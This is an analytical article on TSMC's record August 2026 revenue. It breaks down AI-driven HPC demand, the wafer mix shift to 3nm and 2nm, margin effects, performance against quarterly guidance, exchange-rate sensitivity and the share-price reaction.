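August 2026 accounted for 34% of third-quarter revenue, but its mix of chips may have differed from the quarter's. If each August's mix matched its quarter's, HPC revenue rose from about NT$191 billion in August 2025 to NT$350 billion in August 2026. That rise would be 89% of the NT$179 billion increase in total revenue.

This result doesn't depend much on the assumption. Phones could have supplied half of the yearly increase only if TSMC's smartphone revenue had reached about NT$190 billion in August 2026, which is three-fifths of its smartphone revenue for the whole quarter. Phone makers prepare for launches over more than one month, and total revenue in September was almost as high as in August. The conclusion that HPC drove August's 53.3% yearly growth is therefore fairly secure, even without a monthly breakdown.

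The 10.1% rise from July, or NT$47 billion, is harder to attribute because the quarterly split is compatible with phones having supplied all of it or none. If smartphone revenue was NT$73 billion in July and NT$120 billion in both August and September, the three months would add up to the quarter's estimated total and phones would account for the entire rise. July's smartphone revenue would then have been about a fifth below the second quarter's monthly average, which is low for the month before deliveries for a launch pick up, but not impossible. If smartphone revenue was instead a steady NT$105 billion a month, the whole rise came from other chips.

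The growth most likely had a mixture of causes, as the analysts cited by Chang and Kao suggested on the day. But the evidence that AI was the main cause is much stronger for the yearly growth rate than for the monthly one, and without the monthly rise, August would only have equalled July and not set a record.

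## Wafers, prices and full factories

Chen and Chen reported in *TSMC 3Q25 earnings hit a record high with gross margin near 60%* that TSMC's 5nm and 3nm production lines were already running at full capacity in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, the company's quarterly revenue was 41% higher in US dollars. Revenue can grow this much even when existing lines are full, because TSMC can add lines, get more wafers out of the old ones, or sell wafers for more.

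A simple identity separates these effects:

wafer revenue = wafers shipped × average revenue per wafer

Average revenue per wafer can rise because customers pay more for the same wafer (price) or because they buy more of the expensive kinds (mix). Suppose a factory ships 100 wafers a month at a price of 10 each, then converts some equipment so that 20 of the 100 come from a newer node and sell for 15 each. Monthly revenue rises from 1,000 to 1,100 on the same number of wafers, so the average goes up 10% even though the price of the older kind hasn't changed.

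### Volume against price and mix

TSMC reports its shipments in 12-inch wafer equivalents, so a 2nm wafer counts the same as one made on a twenty-year-old process. The table below uses the shipments and revenue from TSMC's *Operating Results Review* for the last quarter of 2025.

| Period | Wafers shipped (million) | Revenue (US$ billion) | Revenue per wafer (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.91 | 90.08 | 6,980 |
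| 2025 | 15.02 | 122.42 | 8,150 |
| July–September 2025 | 4.09 | 33.10 | 8,100 |
| October–December 2025 | 3.96 | 33.73 | 8,520 |

The last column overstates the price of a wafer because it divides total revenue, which includes advanced packaging, by the number of wafers. In October 2025, packaging was approaching 10% of total revenue, according to Webull. The column is more useful for comparing periods.

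TSMC's revenue in US dollars grew 35.9% in 2025, with almost equal contributions from shipping more wafers and earning more on each. It shipped 16.4% more wafers than in 2024, and revenue per wafer rose 16.8%. The balance varied a lot within the year. SemiWiki's *TSMC's Q3 2025 Earnings* puts the yearly growth in third-quarter shipments at 22.4%, which implies that revenue per wafer grew about 15%. In the fourth quarter, TSMC shipped 3.0% fewer wafers than in the third but earned 1.9% more in US dollars.

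heise online's *Chip manufacturing* read those fourth-quarter results as a sign that chip prices were rising. That may be right, but the figures don't establish it. Revenue per wafer rose by about 5% in US dollars while 3nm went from 23% to 28% of wafer revenue, and a shift like that raises the average even if every price stays put.

For the third quarter of 2026, the split has to be estimated. In the October call, Huang attributed a fall in inventory days to higher wafer shipments, but his prepared remarks, as 张 transcribed them, didn't include a number. 박's account of the results has no wafer count either. TSMC's costs offer a rough way round this. A gross margin of 66.4% on revenue of NT$1,494.24 billion means that the goods sold cost about NT$502 billion to make, 25% more than the NT$401 billion of a year earlier. How many more wafers that bought depends on what happened to the average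 cost of making one:

| Assumed change in cost per wafer | Wafers shipped (million) | Growth in wafers | Growth in revenue per wafer (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | 25% | 13% |
| +5% | 4.87 | 19% | 18% |
| +10% | 4.65 | 14% | 24% |
| +15% | 4.44 | 9% | 30% |

The average cost per wafer rose by about 3% between 2024 and 2025. It probably rose faster in 2026, because TSMC was starting 2nm production and wafers from a new process are expensive to make in the first months. If so, price and mix accounted for at least half of the year's growth in US dollars, and possibly much more. This is a best guess, because productivity gains could have lowered the cost per wafer.

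### The move to 3nm and 2nm

The change in mix is much better documented. In July, TSMC published the shares of wafer revenue for the second quarter of 2026, and 黃 (2026) reported those for the third quarter in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. TSMC doesn't publish wafer revenue itself in these results, so the revenue columns in the next table multiply each share by total revenue instead. The changes are calculated before rounding.

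| Node | Share, April–June 2026 | Share, July–September 2026 | Revenue, April–June (NT$ billion) | Revenue, July–September (NT$ billion) | Change (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nm | 3% | 8% | 38 | 120 | +81 |
| 3nm | 30% | 33% | 381 | 493 | +112 |
| 5nm | 33% | 28% | 419 | 418 | −1 |
| 7nm | 11% | 10% | 140 | 149 | +10 |
| Older nodes | 23% | 21% | 292 | 314 | +22 |

The two newest nodes account for NT$193 billion of the NT$224 billion increase, or 86%. Sales at 5nm were about flat, though rounding in the shares means they could have fallen or risen by up to 3%. The 5nm share fell by five percentage points only because total revenue grew. Using total revenue somewhat overstates sales at every node, but it distorts the comparison between nodes only if packaging grew at a very different rate from wafers.

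The pattern is similar over the full year. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC earned 23% of its wafer revenue at 3nm, 37% at 5nm and 14% at 7nm, and reported no 2nm sales. By the same method, 3nm revenue roughly doubled over the following year, from US$7.6 billion to US$15.4 billion, and 2nm added US$3.7 billion. Together, 3nm and 2nm accounted for about 85% of the growth. Sales at 5nm grew by around 7%, and sales at 7nm barely grew.

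If the mix in each August matched that of its quarter, 3nm and 2nm supplied about three-quarters of the NT$179 billion by which August 2026 beat August 2025. (The fraction is lower than 85% because this comparison is in New Taiwan dollars.)

The 2nm chips TSMC delivered in August had been in its factories for months. Its inventories rose by 7 days to 87 days in the second quarter, which TSMC attributed mainly to the 2nm ramp, and fell to 82 days in the third as shipments increased. This is consistent with many of the wafers started in spring reaching customers in summer.

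The new iPhones use 2nm chips, but they probably don't account for all of the growth in 2nm revenue. That revenue rose by about NT$81 billion in the quarter, while TSMC's whole smartphone business grew by only NT$28 billion to NT$34 billion. Either some phone processors moved to 2nm from older nodes, or customers outside the phone business were already buying a fair amount of 2nm, and probably both happened. When a phone processor moves off 3nm, it also frees 3nm capacity that TSMC can sell to designers of data-centre chips.

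### How TSMC found more capacity

Revenue from 3nm rose by roughly 25% to 34% in a single quarter, even though the process was established and its lines had been full a year earlier. That is more puzzling than the rise at the new node, which started from almost nothing and was bound to grow quickly.

The new 3nm factories TSMC is adding can't explain it, because the first, in Tainan, isn't due to start volume production until the first half of 2027, according to 张's transcript. The second Arizona factory should follow in the third quarter of 2027, and two more, one in Japan and another in Tainan, in 2028. Wei said in October that TSMC generally used to stop adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target. Building new 3nm factories after 2nm has already gone into production is a departure from that practice, and decent evidence that the company expects the shortage to last.

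For 2026, TSMC had to rely on the factories it already had. In July, Wei said the company was converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers, raising productivity to get more wafers from each site, and shifting capacity among 7nm, 5nm and 3nm. TSMC hasn't said how many wafers each measure added, so it's also unknown how much of the growth at 3nm came from higher prices.

Machines converted to 3nm no longer make 5nm wafers, so 5nm sales can be flat, or even fall, while customers still want more of those wafers. Some customers will also have chosen 3nm for their new designs, and the revenue shares look the same whether 5nm sales are held back by conversion or by that choice.

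2nm supply is due to grow sooner. In October, TSMC was increasing production at several phases of its Hsinchu and Kaohsiung sites, and it expected annual capacity for the 2nm family to more than double in 2027.

Advanced packaging, like wafers, is a constraint. In July, Wei said the gap between supply and demand for it was still very large. According to 台灣產經新聞網's *台積電2026年第二季法說會* (2026), he conceded that the shortage had become a limit on customers' growth.

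This gives TSMC a reason to want its competitors' packaging to succeed. Wei welcomed other companies' packaging methods, such as Intel's EMIB, and StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* summarises his reasoning: packaging and wafer-making are separate businesses, and packaging is in short supply, so rival packaging helps TSMC sell wafers. A customer that can't get its chips packaged has little reason to buy more of them. If Intel packages the chips, TSMC loses the packaging fee but still sells the wafers.

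Packaging capacity may stay tight even as TSMC expands it, because packages are getting larger and each one takes up more room on the packaging line. By October the company was mass-producing packages five times the size of the largest pattern a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and it was developing packages nine and fourteen times the size of that pattern.

### Prices

With customers queuing for capacity, TSMC could presumably charge more, but it has spoken about pricing cautiously and given no numbers. In July, Wei joked that he envied memory makers' margins, but said TSMC wanted to be its customers' most trusted partner and wasn't after extreme short-term pricing. *台積電法說7大亮點 魏哲家談AI、不漲價一次看* (吳, 2026) summarized this in its headline as "no price rises".

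That goes further than his reported words, since a company can reject extreme pricing and still raise prices steadily. By October, Wei's emphasis had moved to flexible pricing. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* reports him describing a strategy in which the price depends on the technology and on where TSMC makes the wafer. Overseas factories cost more to run, so a customer who wants American-made wafers may have to pay the difference. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who took the October call as a sign that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

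None of this shows how much of the 2026 growth came from charging more for the same wafer. The rise in gross margin over the year, from 59.5% to 66.4%, would be consistent with price increases, but also with fuller factories, cheaper production and a weaker New Taiwan dollar. TSMC attributed the second-quarter rise in its margin to cost improvements and higher utilisation, meaning that a larger share of its capacity was in use, and didn't mention prices.

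### Sales as a measure of supply

Once a factory is full, its sales depend on how much it can make rather than how much customers order, and its revenue doesn't include the orders it can't fill.

Suppose TSMC can make 100 units of a chip a month and customers want 130. It sells 100. If demand then falls 15% to 110, it still sells 100, and its monthly reports show no change. If it then converts some equipment and can make 108, sales rise 8% despite the lower demand. So for the newest nodes, sales in a month like August 2026 are mainly evidence of how quickly TSMC's output was growing. Demand at the prices TSMC was charging was at least as high as those sales, and may have been much higher.

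It is hard to say how far demand exceeds supply. According to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), Wei said in October that the gap was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. But unfilled orders are a poor measure of what customers would buy. A customer who expects to receive only part of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and could cut the request once supply improves. Wei's own remark that his customers' forecasts add up to too much also suggests that orders overstate demand. It seems safe to conclude that August's revenue understated demand for the most advanced chips, but not that it did so by the full amount of unfilled orders.

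The argument also doesn't apply to everything TSMC makes. Wei said in July that demand for its older processes was "not that strong" outside a few areas, such as power-management chips and image sensors. Where demand is weak, TSMC's sales probably do follow it. Nodes older than 7nm still brought in about a fifth of wafer revenue in the third quarter.

### What the 2nm ramp did to the margin

TSMC's revenue set a record in the third quarter of 2026, but its gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the decline to larger shipments of 2nm chips, as does the company.

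The most advanced product lowers the margin because most of the cost of a new process comes early. TSMC has to buy the equipment and write off its cost over the following years, whether a line makes a few wafers a month or runs at full capacity. At first, it spreads those costs over a small number of wafers, and a new process usually yields fewer working chips per wafer than a mature one, though Wei described 2nm yields as good. The margin on the node improves as output rises.

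In July, Huang had warned investors that the 2nm ramp would take about 3 to 4 percentage points off TSMC's gross margin in the second half of the year. He expected strong demand, productivity gains and shifting capacity between nodes to make up part of the loss, and forecast a third-quarter margin of 65% to 67%. The actual margin was 66.4%, slightly above the middle of that range. If 2nm reduced the margin as much as he expected, other factors raised it by roughly 2 to 3 points. The exchange rate can't explain the better result, since it averaged almost exactly the NT$32 to the US dollar that the forecast assumed.

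The same numbers give a rough estimate of TSMC's low margin on 2nm. If the total margin would have been 3 to 4 points higher without 2nm, the rest of the business had a margin of about 69% to 70%. Since 2nm made up 8% of sales and the total margin was 66.4%, the margin on 2nm must have been between 20% and 32%. It would have been lower still if Huang's 3 to 4 points were only the additional reduction since the second quarter, when TSMC was already selling some 2nm wafers.

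At a margin of 20% to 32%, the 2nm chips sold in the third quarter cost NT$81 billion to NT$95 billion to make. TSMC's total costs were only about NT$101 billion higher than a year earlier, so 2nm would account for most of the increase, leaving little for additional wafers at other nodes unless those had become cheaper to make. This favours the lower rows of the earlier table, in which TSMC shipped perhaps 10% to 15% more wafers and earned much more on each. The inference is weak on its own because it relies on a forecast and rounded shares, but it is consistent with the shift in mix.

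Gross profit rose 15%, from about NT$860 billion in the second quarter to NT$992 billion in the third, but revenue rose 17.6%, so the gross margin fell. Each additional NT$100 of revenue brought in about NT$59 of gross profit, compared with an average of almost NT$68 in the second quarter.

TSMC expected the pressure on its margin to continue. It forecast a fourth-quarter margin of 66% at the midpoint, with both 2nm production and the overseas factories lowering the result. It estimated that the overseas factories would reduce its margin by close to 2 percentage points in 2026, and expected that reduction to grow to 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more American factories start up.

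## August against the third-quarter guidance

On 16 July 2026, TSMC told investors to expect between US$44.6 billion and US$45.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter, on the assumption that a US dollar would be worth NT$32. The midpoint, US$45.2 billion, was 12% above second-quarter revenue and 37% above revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A company should be able to forecast its sales fairly well when its newest factories are full, because sales then depend mostly on its own output.

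August's revenue made it likely that TSMC would finish the quarter above that range, and it did, by about 2%. But the company had reached or passed the top of its range in each of the previous five quarters, so much of this was predictable before the August report.

### What August had to deliver

Converted to New Taiwan dollars, the currency of the monthly reports, the range is:

- Bottom: US$44.6 billion × 32 = NT$1,427.2 billion
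- Midpoint: US$45.2 billion × 32 = NT$1,446.4 billion
- Top: US$45.8 billion × 32 = NT$1,465.6 billion

Spread evenly over three months, the third-quarter guidance is NT$476 billion to NT$489 billion a month. July's revenue of NT$467.58 billion was a record but still below that range. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's July sales hit record high* (2026) reported on 10 August that August and September would have to average between NT$479.81 billion and NT$499.01 billion for the quarter to finish within the guidance.

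Both of those figures are higher than July's revenue, so TSMC needed another record in at least one of the two remaining months to reach even the bottom of its range. The company had therefore nearly forecast a new record a month before the August report, and only the size of that record could be real news.

TSMC's August revenue was NT$514.81 billion, 3.2% above the top of the required average range. The table below gives the revenue TSMC still needed after each report.

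| Point in the range | Needed per month after July (NT$ billion) | Needed in September after August (NT$ billion) | September's change from August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 479.8 | 444.8 | −13.6% |
| Midpoint | 489.4 | 464.0 | −9.9% |
| Top | 499.0 | 483.2 | −6.1% |

TSMC's revenue for July and August was NT$982.4 billion, or 68% of the midpoint of its third-quarter guidance. That was NT$18.1 billion ahead of an even pace towards the midpoint, a lead nearly as large as the NT$19.2 billion (1.3%) between the midpoint and the top of the range. September revenue equal to a third of the midpoint would therefore have brought the quarter's total to just below the top.

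The analysts cited by Chang and Kao on 10 September thought TSMC was on track to meet its guidance and "possibly exceed" it. Their caution was reasonable, because a fall in revenue of more than 6.1% in September would have kept the quarter from exceeding the guidance, and a fall of more than 13.6% would have left it below the range. Monthly revenue had fallen by more than 6.1% in five of the nineteen months from February 2025 to August 2026, and by more than 13.6% in two of those five.

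July and August supplied 66.6% of third-quarter revenue in 2025. If they supplied the same share in 2026, the quarter's total would be about NT$1,476 billion, or US$46.1 billion at the assumed exchange rate, which is a little under 1% above the top of TSMC's guidance range. One earlier year is weak evidence, but it suggests that TSMC was more likely than not to beat its guidance.

### Why the exchange rate had to be watched

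These calculations assume an average exchange rate of NT$32 to the US dollar. If the New Taiwan dollar turns out weaker than that, revenue can appear to beat the guidance in New Taiwan dollars when it doesn't in US dollars. A stronger New Taiwan dollar can hide a beat.

Both kinds of error would have been large in the second quarter of 2025. TSMC (2025) forecast revenue of US$28.4 billion to US$29.2 billion at NT$32.5 to the US dollar, or NT$923 billion to NT$949 billion. The monthly reports added up to NT$933.8 billion, slightly below the midpoint. But the New Taiwan dollar had risen to about NT$31.1 to the US dollar, so revenue was about US$30.1 billion, 3% above the top of the range.

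The opposite happened in the next quarter. TSMC (2025) forecast revenue of US$31.8 billion to US$33.0 billion, this time assuming an exchange rate of NT$29.0 to the US dollar. The top of that range converts to NT$957 billion, and revenue in the monthly reports exceeded it by 3.4%. The actual exchange rate averaged NT$29.9, which accounted for most of the apparent excess. In US dollars, revenue was only 0.3% above the top of the range.

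A difference of NT$0.50 in the average exchange rate would have changed third-quarter 2026 revenue by about US$0.7 billion, more than half the width of the guidance range. Press conversions weren't much help in choosing a rate. Focus Taiwan's US dollar figure for July implies NT$32.2 to the dollar and Chang and Kao's for August implies NT$31.5, but the average probably moved much less than that between the two months.

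The following table gives third-quarter revenue in billions of US dollars for several exchange rates and three possible levels of September revenue, based on information available on 10 September.

| Average NT$ per US$ | September at NT$444.8 billion | September at NT$483.2 billion | September equal to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| 32.0 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| 32.5 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 46.1 |
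| 33.0 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 45.4 |

If September revenue matched August's, TSMC would beat its guidance unless the exchange rate averaged more than about NT$32.7 to the US dollar. If September was weak, the exchange rate could determine whether TSMC beat its guidance. In its April and July earnings calls, TSMC listed the exchange rate as a factor affecting its profitability and said it had no control over the rate.

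### The outcome

September's revenue was NT$511.86 billion, which brought the third-quarter total to NT$1,494.24 billion. On 15 October, TSMC reported the quarter's revenue in US dollars as $46.72 billion, 2.0% above the top of its guidance range and 3.4% above the midpoint.

Third-quarter revenue exceeded the guidance range because August and September were both strong. Compared with an even monthly pace towards the midpoint, July was about NT$15 billion short, August NT$33 billion ahead and September NT$30 billion ahead. Without a strong September, the quarter would have ended at about the top of the range.

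As of 8 October, TSMC had published revenue for all three months but no US dollar total, so whether revenue had beaten the guidance still depended, strictly speaking, on the exchange rate. The quarter's NT$1,494.24 billion is more than US$45.8 billion only if the average rate is below about NT$32.63 to the dollar.

There was little doubt that TSMC had beaten its guidance, because the exchange rate would have had to average 2% above the company's assumption to bring revenue back within the range. Business Standard's *TSMC Q3 revenue surges 50% to $46.71 billion, beats market forecast* (2026) had also already put the quarter's revenue within US$10 million of the figure TSMC later published. The actual exchange rate averaged NT$31.98, almost exactly the NT$32 in the guidance, so TSMC beat the top of its range by 2.0% in both currencies.

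The objection is even less convincing if it means that TSMC beat its guidance because the New Taiwan dollar was weak. The weaker currency did raise yearly growth measured in New Taiwan dollars, as Nordqvist points out in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026). But TSMC had already allowed for this by assuming a rate of NT$32 in its guidance, and sales still exceeded the top of that guidance by about US$0.9 billion.

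### How often TSMC beats its guidance

Beating guidance is only surprising if a company often fails to do so, and TSMC used to finish inside its range. For the last quarter of 2024, TSMC (2024) forecast revenue of US$26.1 billion to US$26.9 billion, and its later growth figures imply US$26.88 billion, just short of the top. In the first quarter of 2025, its revenue was US$25.53 billion against guidance of US$25.0 billion to US$25.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable (2025).

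TSMC's revenue has reached or passed the top of its guidance range in every quarter since then, sometimes narrowly. In January 2026, TSMC (2026) forecast first-quarter revenue of at most US$35.8 billion, and actual revenue was US$35.90 billion. In April, TSMC (2026) forecast at most US$40.2 billion for the second quarter, and revenue matched that figure exactly.

| Quarter | Guidance (US$ billion) | Result (US$ billion) | Compared with the top | Compared with the midpoint |
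|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 26.1–26.9 | 26.88 | −0.1% | +1.4% |
| January–March 2025 | 25.0–25.8 | 25.53 | −1.0% | +0.5% |
| April–June 2025 | 28.4–29.2 | 30.07 | +3.0% | +4.4% |
| July–September 2025 | 31.8–33.0 | 33.10 | +0.3% | +2.2% |
| October–December 2025 | 32.2–33.4 | 33.73 | +1.0% | +2.8% |
| January–March 2026 | 34.6–35.8 | 35.90 | +0.3% | +2.0% |
| April–June 2026 | 39.0–40.2 | 40.20 | 0.0% | +1.5% |
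| July–September 2026 | 44.6–45.8 | 46.72 | +2.0% | +3.4% |

All eight results are above the midpoint. If results were equally likely to fall above or below it, the probability of eight in a row above would be 1 in 256, assuming the quarters are independent. They probably aren't, since all eight belong to the same AI boom and an underestimate of demand in one quarter could carry over into the next. Still, the simplest explanation is that TSMC sets its range cautiously.

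There are good reasons for TSMC's guidance to be both cautious and accurate. The company publishes it two weeks into the quarter, and because a wafer takes months to process, many of the chips it will deliver are already in its factories. It therefore knows much more about the next ten weeks than an outside analyst. It also has more to lose from missing a forecast than from beating one. In July, Wei said the company was "being prudent" in its planning, though he didn't say that it deliberately set its revenue guidance low.

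This record can be used to estimate how surprising August's revenue was. In the seven quarters before the third quarter of 2026, revenue beat the midpoint of the guidance by 2.1% on average. Adding 2.1% to the new midpoint in July would have given a forecast of about US$46.2 billion, which is above the top of the range and equals NT$1,477 billion at NT$32 to the US dollar. After July's revenue came out, that forecast implied an average of about NT$505 billion for August and September.

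August revenue beat that expectation by NT$10 billion, or 2%. If the extra came from deliveries brought forward from September, the estimate for the quarter didn't change. If it was a one-off gain followed by a normal September, the estimate rose by 0.7%, and if September was equally strong, it rose by 1.4%. The quarter's final revenue was 1.2% above the July estimate, so September was also stronger than expected.

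The estimate is rough, because the earlier beats ranged from 0.5% to 4.4%, and a different choice of quarters would change the average. August's revenue was 53.3% higher than a year earlier, but almost all of that growth could be expected from the company's forecast and the amount by which it usually beats that forecast. The unexpected part was around 1% of a quarter's revenue.

### The forecast for the whole of 2026

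TSMC also forecasts its full-year sales growth in US dollars, and it raised that forecast three times in 2026. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC forecast growth of close to 30% in January, above 30% in April, and slightly above 40% in July. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported an October forecast of about 44%.

Since TSMC earned US$122.42 billion in 2025, each forecast implies a total for 2026:

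| Forecast made in | Growth in US$ | Implied revenue for 2026 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| January | close to 30% | about 159 |
| April | above 30% | more than 159 |
| July | slightly above 40% | more than 171 |
| October | about 44% | about 176 |

The April forecast is best read as a minimum. TSMC had revenue of US$35.9 billion in the first quarter and expected about US$39.6 billion in the second. Growth of exactly 30% for the year would have meant average revenue of US$41.8 billion in each of the last two quarters, only slightly more than in the second. By October, the company expected those two quarters to average about US$50 billion.

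July's full-year forecast was much more demanding, and August's record revenue was in line with it rather than far ahead. By the end of August, TSMC's 2026 revenue had reached roughly US$106.8 billion. To reach 40% growth for the year, the company needed another US$64.6 billion in the last four months, or about US$16.1 billion a month. August's revenue was also about US$16.1 billion, so the remaining months had to match that record on average.

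The October increase in the 2026 growth forecast to 44% adds almost nothing to the quarterly figures published the same day. TSMC had earned US$122.8 billion in nine months, and the midpoint of its fourth-quarter guidance was US$53.3 billion. Together they make US$176.1 billion, which is 43.9% more than in 2025. The bottom and top of the guidance would give growth of 43.0% and 44.7%.

Third-quarter revenue was US$1.5 billion above the midpoint of TSMC's guidance, which explains only part of the increase in the full-year forecast. If "slightly above 40%" meant 41%, the forecast rose by about US$3.5 billion between July and October, so the remaining US$2 billion came from a better outlook for the fourth quarter. If it meant closer to 40%, the fourth quarter accounts for more of the increase.

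### October and the fourth quarter

For October to December, TSMC forecast revenue of US$52.3 billion to US$54.3 billion, assuming an exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar. The midpoint is 14% above the third quarter's revenue and 58% above revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. The range is US$2.0 billion wide, up from US$1.2 billion in each of the previous five quarters, even though the midpoint rose from US$32.4 billion to US$45.2 billion over those quarters. The widening may only reflect TSMC's growth, because the new range is just under 4% of its midpoint, about the same as for the third quarter of 2025.

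In New Taiwan dollars, the range is NT$1,663 billion to NT$1,727 billion. October's NT$586.89 billion was about 35% of the midpoint. 黃 calculated that November and December would have to average NT$569.9 billion for TSMC to reach the top of the range, which is 2.9% less than October. To reach the bottom, they would have to average NT$538.1 billion, or 8.3% less.

October therefore resembles August, a record month that leaves TSMC room to slow down and still meet its guidance. But the comparison with 2025 is less encouraging than it was for August. October supplied 35.1% of fourth-quarter revenue that year, because November and December were both weaker. The same share in 2026 would bring the quarter to NT$1,671 billion, or US$52.5 billion at the assumed rate, near the bottom of the range. The same method was 1.2% too low for the third quarter, and if it is equally low this time, fourth-quarter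 revenue would be close to the midpoint of the range.

TSMC's record against its guidance suggests a higher figure. Revenue beat the midpoint by an average of 2.3% over the eight quarters in the table, and a beat of that size in the third quarter would bring in US$54.5 billion, just above the top of the range. The two methods differ by US$2 billion, the full width of the range, so one month's revenue alone is weak evidence of where in the range TSMC will finish, or whether it will finish above it.

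The exchange rate adds to the uncertainty. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Reports 59.7% October Revenue Gain* (2026) repeats CNBC's conversion of October revenue to US$17.88 billion, which implies NT$32.8 to the US dollar. At the assumed rate of NT$31.8, October's revenue would be US$18.46 billion. Reaching the top of the guidance requires an average of US$18.1 billion a month, and reaching the midpoint requires US$17.8 billion. October was therefore ahead of the pace for the top at NT$31.8, but only just ahead of the pace for the midpoint at NT$32.8.

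CNBC may have used the exchange rate on the day of the report, as Chang and Kao appear to have done for August, and a single day's rate can differ a good deal from the quarter's average. TSMC is due to publish November's revenue around 10 December and the quarter's average exchange rate with its full results in January.

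## How investors read the August report

TSMC's shares fell in New York and Taipei in the first trading sessions after it reported record revenue for August. They fell about as much as the broader markets, and dealers blamed oil prices and American interest rates. The record seems to have had little effect on the price, probably because investors had expected most of it.

### The order of events

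TSMC published the figure on Thursday, 10 September, minutes after the Taiwan Stock Exchange closed at 13:30. 高 (2026), in *快訊／台積電開獎！ 8月營收飆5148億再破紀錄*, reported it at 13:35 with the day's closing share price. TSMC's shares fell 0.61% that day, and 东方财富网's *AI芯片需求持续旺盛！台积电8月营收同比猛增53% 创历史新高* (2026) states that they fell before TSMC released the revenue figure.

New York was the first market to open after the release. Its regular session began at 21:30 Taipei time, about eight hours later, and ended at 04:00. Taipei reopened at 09:00.

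The table below lists the sessions in order and compares TSMC with the Taiex, the main index of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of chip companies traded in the United States. The Taipei prices for 9, 11 and 14 September come from Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares edge up as TSMC falls from intraday high* (2026), 林's *快訊／台股收盤大跌755.64點 台積電跌40元至2410* (2026), and 三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台積電跌30元！大盤跌322點失守4萬6 載板、記憶體紛紛倒地*.

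| Session | Relative to the release | TSMC's closing price | Change | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei, 9 September | Before | NT$2,465 | −0.20% | Taiex +0.16% |
| New York, 9 September | Before | US$435.36 | Slightly lower | Chip index +0.37% |
| Taipei, 10 September | Before | NT$2,450 | −0.61% | Taiex −0.51% |
| New York, 10 September | After | US$428.03 | −1.68% | Chip index −2.66% |
| Taipei, 11 September | After | NT$2,410 | −1.63% | Taiex −1.61% |
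| New York, 11 September | After | US$433.24 | +1.22% | Chip index +1.81% |
| Taipei, 14 September | After | NT$2,380 | −1.24% | Taiex −0.70% |

The falls in TSMC's share price in New York on 10 September and in Taipei on 11 September are probably largely the same loss, so adding the two percentages would count much of it twice. The ADRs traded in New York are claims on ordinary TSMC shares, so when their price drops overnight, the Taipei price tends to follow in the morning.

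The share price moves on both days had plausible causes unrelated to TSMC. *油價飆破100美元推升美債殖利率！ 美股道瓊連四跌、台積電ADR跌1.68%* (張, 2026) reports that the war between the United States and Iran had pushed oil above US$100 a barrel. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 4.95%, its highest since October 2023. Traders put the chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week at 70%, up from about 64%. Nvidia, Micron and Intel all fell more than TSMC that day, by 2.4%, 4.9% and 5.6% respectively.

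Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares tumble on Fed rate hike fears* (2026) reported that dealers in Taipei blamed oil as well as the same fear of a rate rise, after US producer prices had risen in August at their fastest monthly pace since May. The selling was broad, with 1,390 stocks falling and 429 rising, according to 黃's *台股重挫755點差點失守月線！電子權值倒一片 外資「連二賣」今提款893億* (2026).

Foreign investors sold NT$89.3 billion more in Taiwanese shares than they bought on 11 September. 三立新聞網's *台股大失血！外資重砍台股892億 提款台積電近200億* reports that TSMC accounted for 8,251 lots of 1,000 shares, worth just under NT$20 billion. Those shares are only about 0.03% of the company. The selling had started before the revenue figure came out. Foreign investors were net sellers of NT$38.3 billion on 10 September, after four days of net buying, according to 黃 (2026), in *台股殺逾600點又拉回！10日線失而復得 外資中斷「連4買」反手砍383億*.

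The ADR's fall after the August report was roughly what we would expect from the fall in the chip index alone. On 10 September the ADR fell 0.6 times as much as the index, and the next day it rose 0.7 times as much. On 14 September it fell 3.5% and the index 5.86%, a ratio of 0.6 again, according to 三立新聞網's *AI安全疑慮升溫、油價突破100美元！美股4大指數收黑 台積電ADR跌3.5%*. But the ratio isn't stable. On 7 October the ADR fell 1.8 times as much as the index, so this comparison could miss a small effect of the report itself.

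Stocks in New York recovered most of the loss on 11 September, when data showed that US consumer prices had risen 3.4% over the year, in line with forecasts (張, 2026, *升息預期已提前反映！美股道瓊終止連4跌強彈509點、台積電ADR漲1.22%*). At that day's close, the ADR was 0.5% and the chip index 0.9% below their last levels before TSMC's August report.

### Why a record may not lift the price

A share's price already reflects what investors expect, so a result should move the price only if it differs from those expectations. Given TSMC's guidance, another record month was almost certain. An investor who also allowed for the company's habit of beating its guidance would have expected about NT$505 billion for August, so about NT$10 billion of the month's revenue was a surprise.

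That surprise is tiny compared with TSMC's market value. The company's profit and earnings per share for the third quarter imply about 25.9 billion shares, worth NT$63.5 trillion at the closing price on 10 September. At a gross margin of about 66%, an extra NT$10 billion of sales adds NT$6.6 billion of gross profit, or NT$0.25 a share, which is far less than the NT$5 steps in which the shares trade.

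August could still have mattered by changing forecasts for later years. If investors had raised their estimate of every future year's profit by 1%, the share should have gained about 1%, or NT$25. But interest rates also affect the price, and their effect can easily be larger. A simple formula for valuing a share shows why:

share price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)

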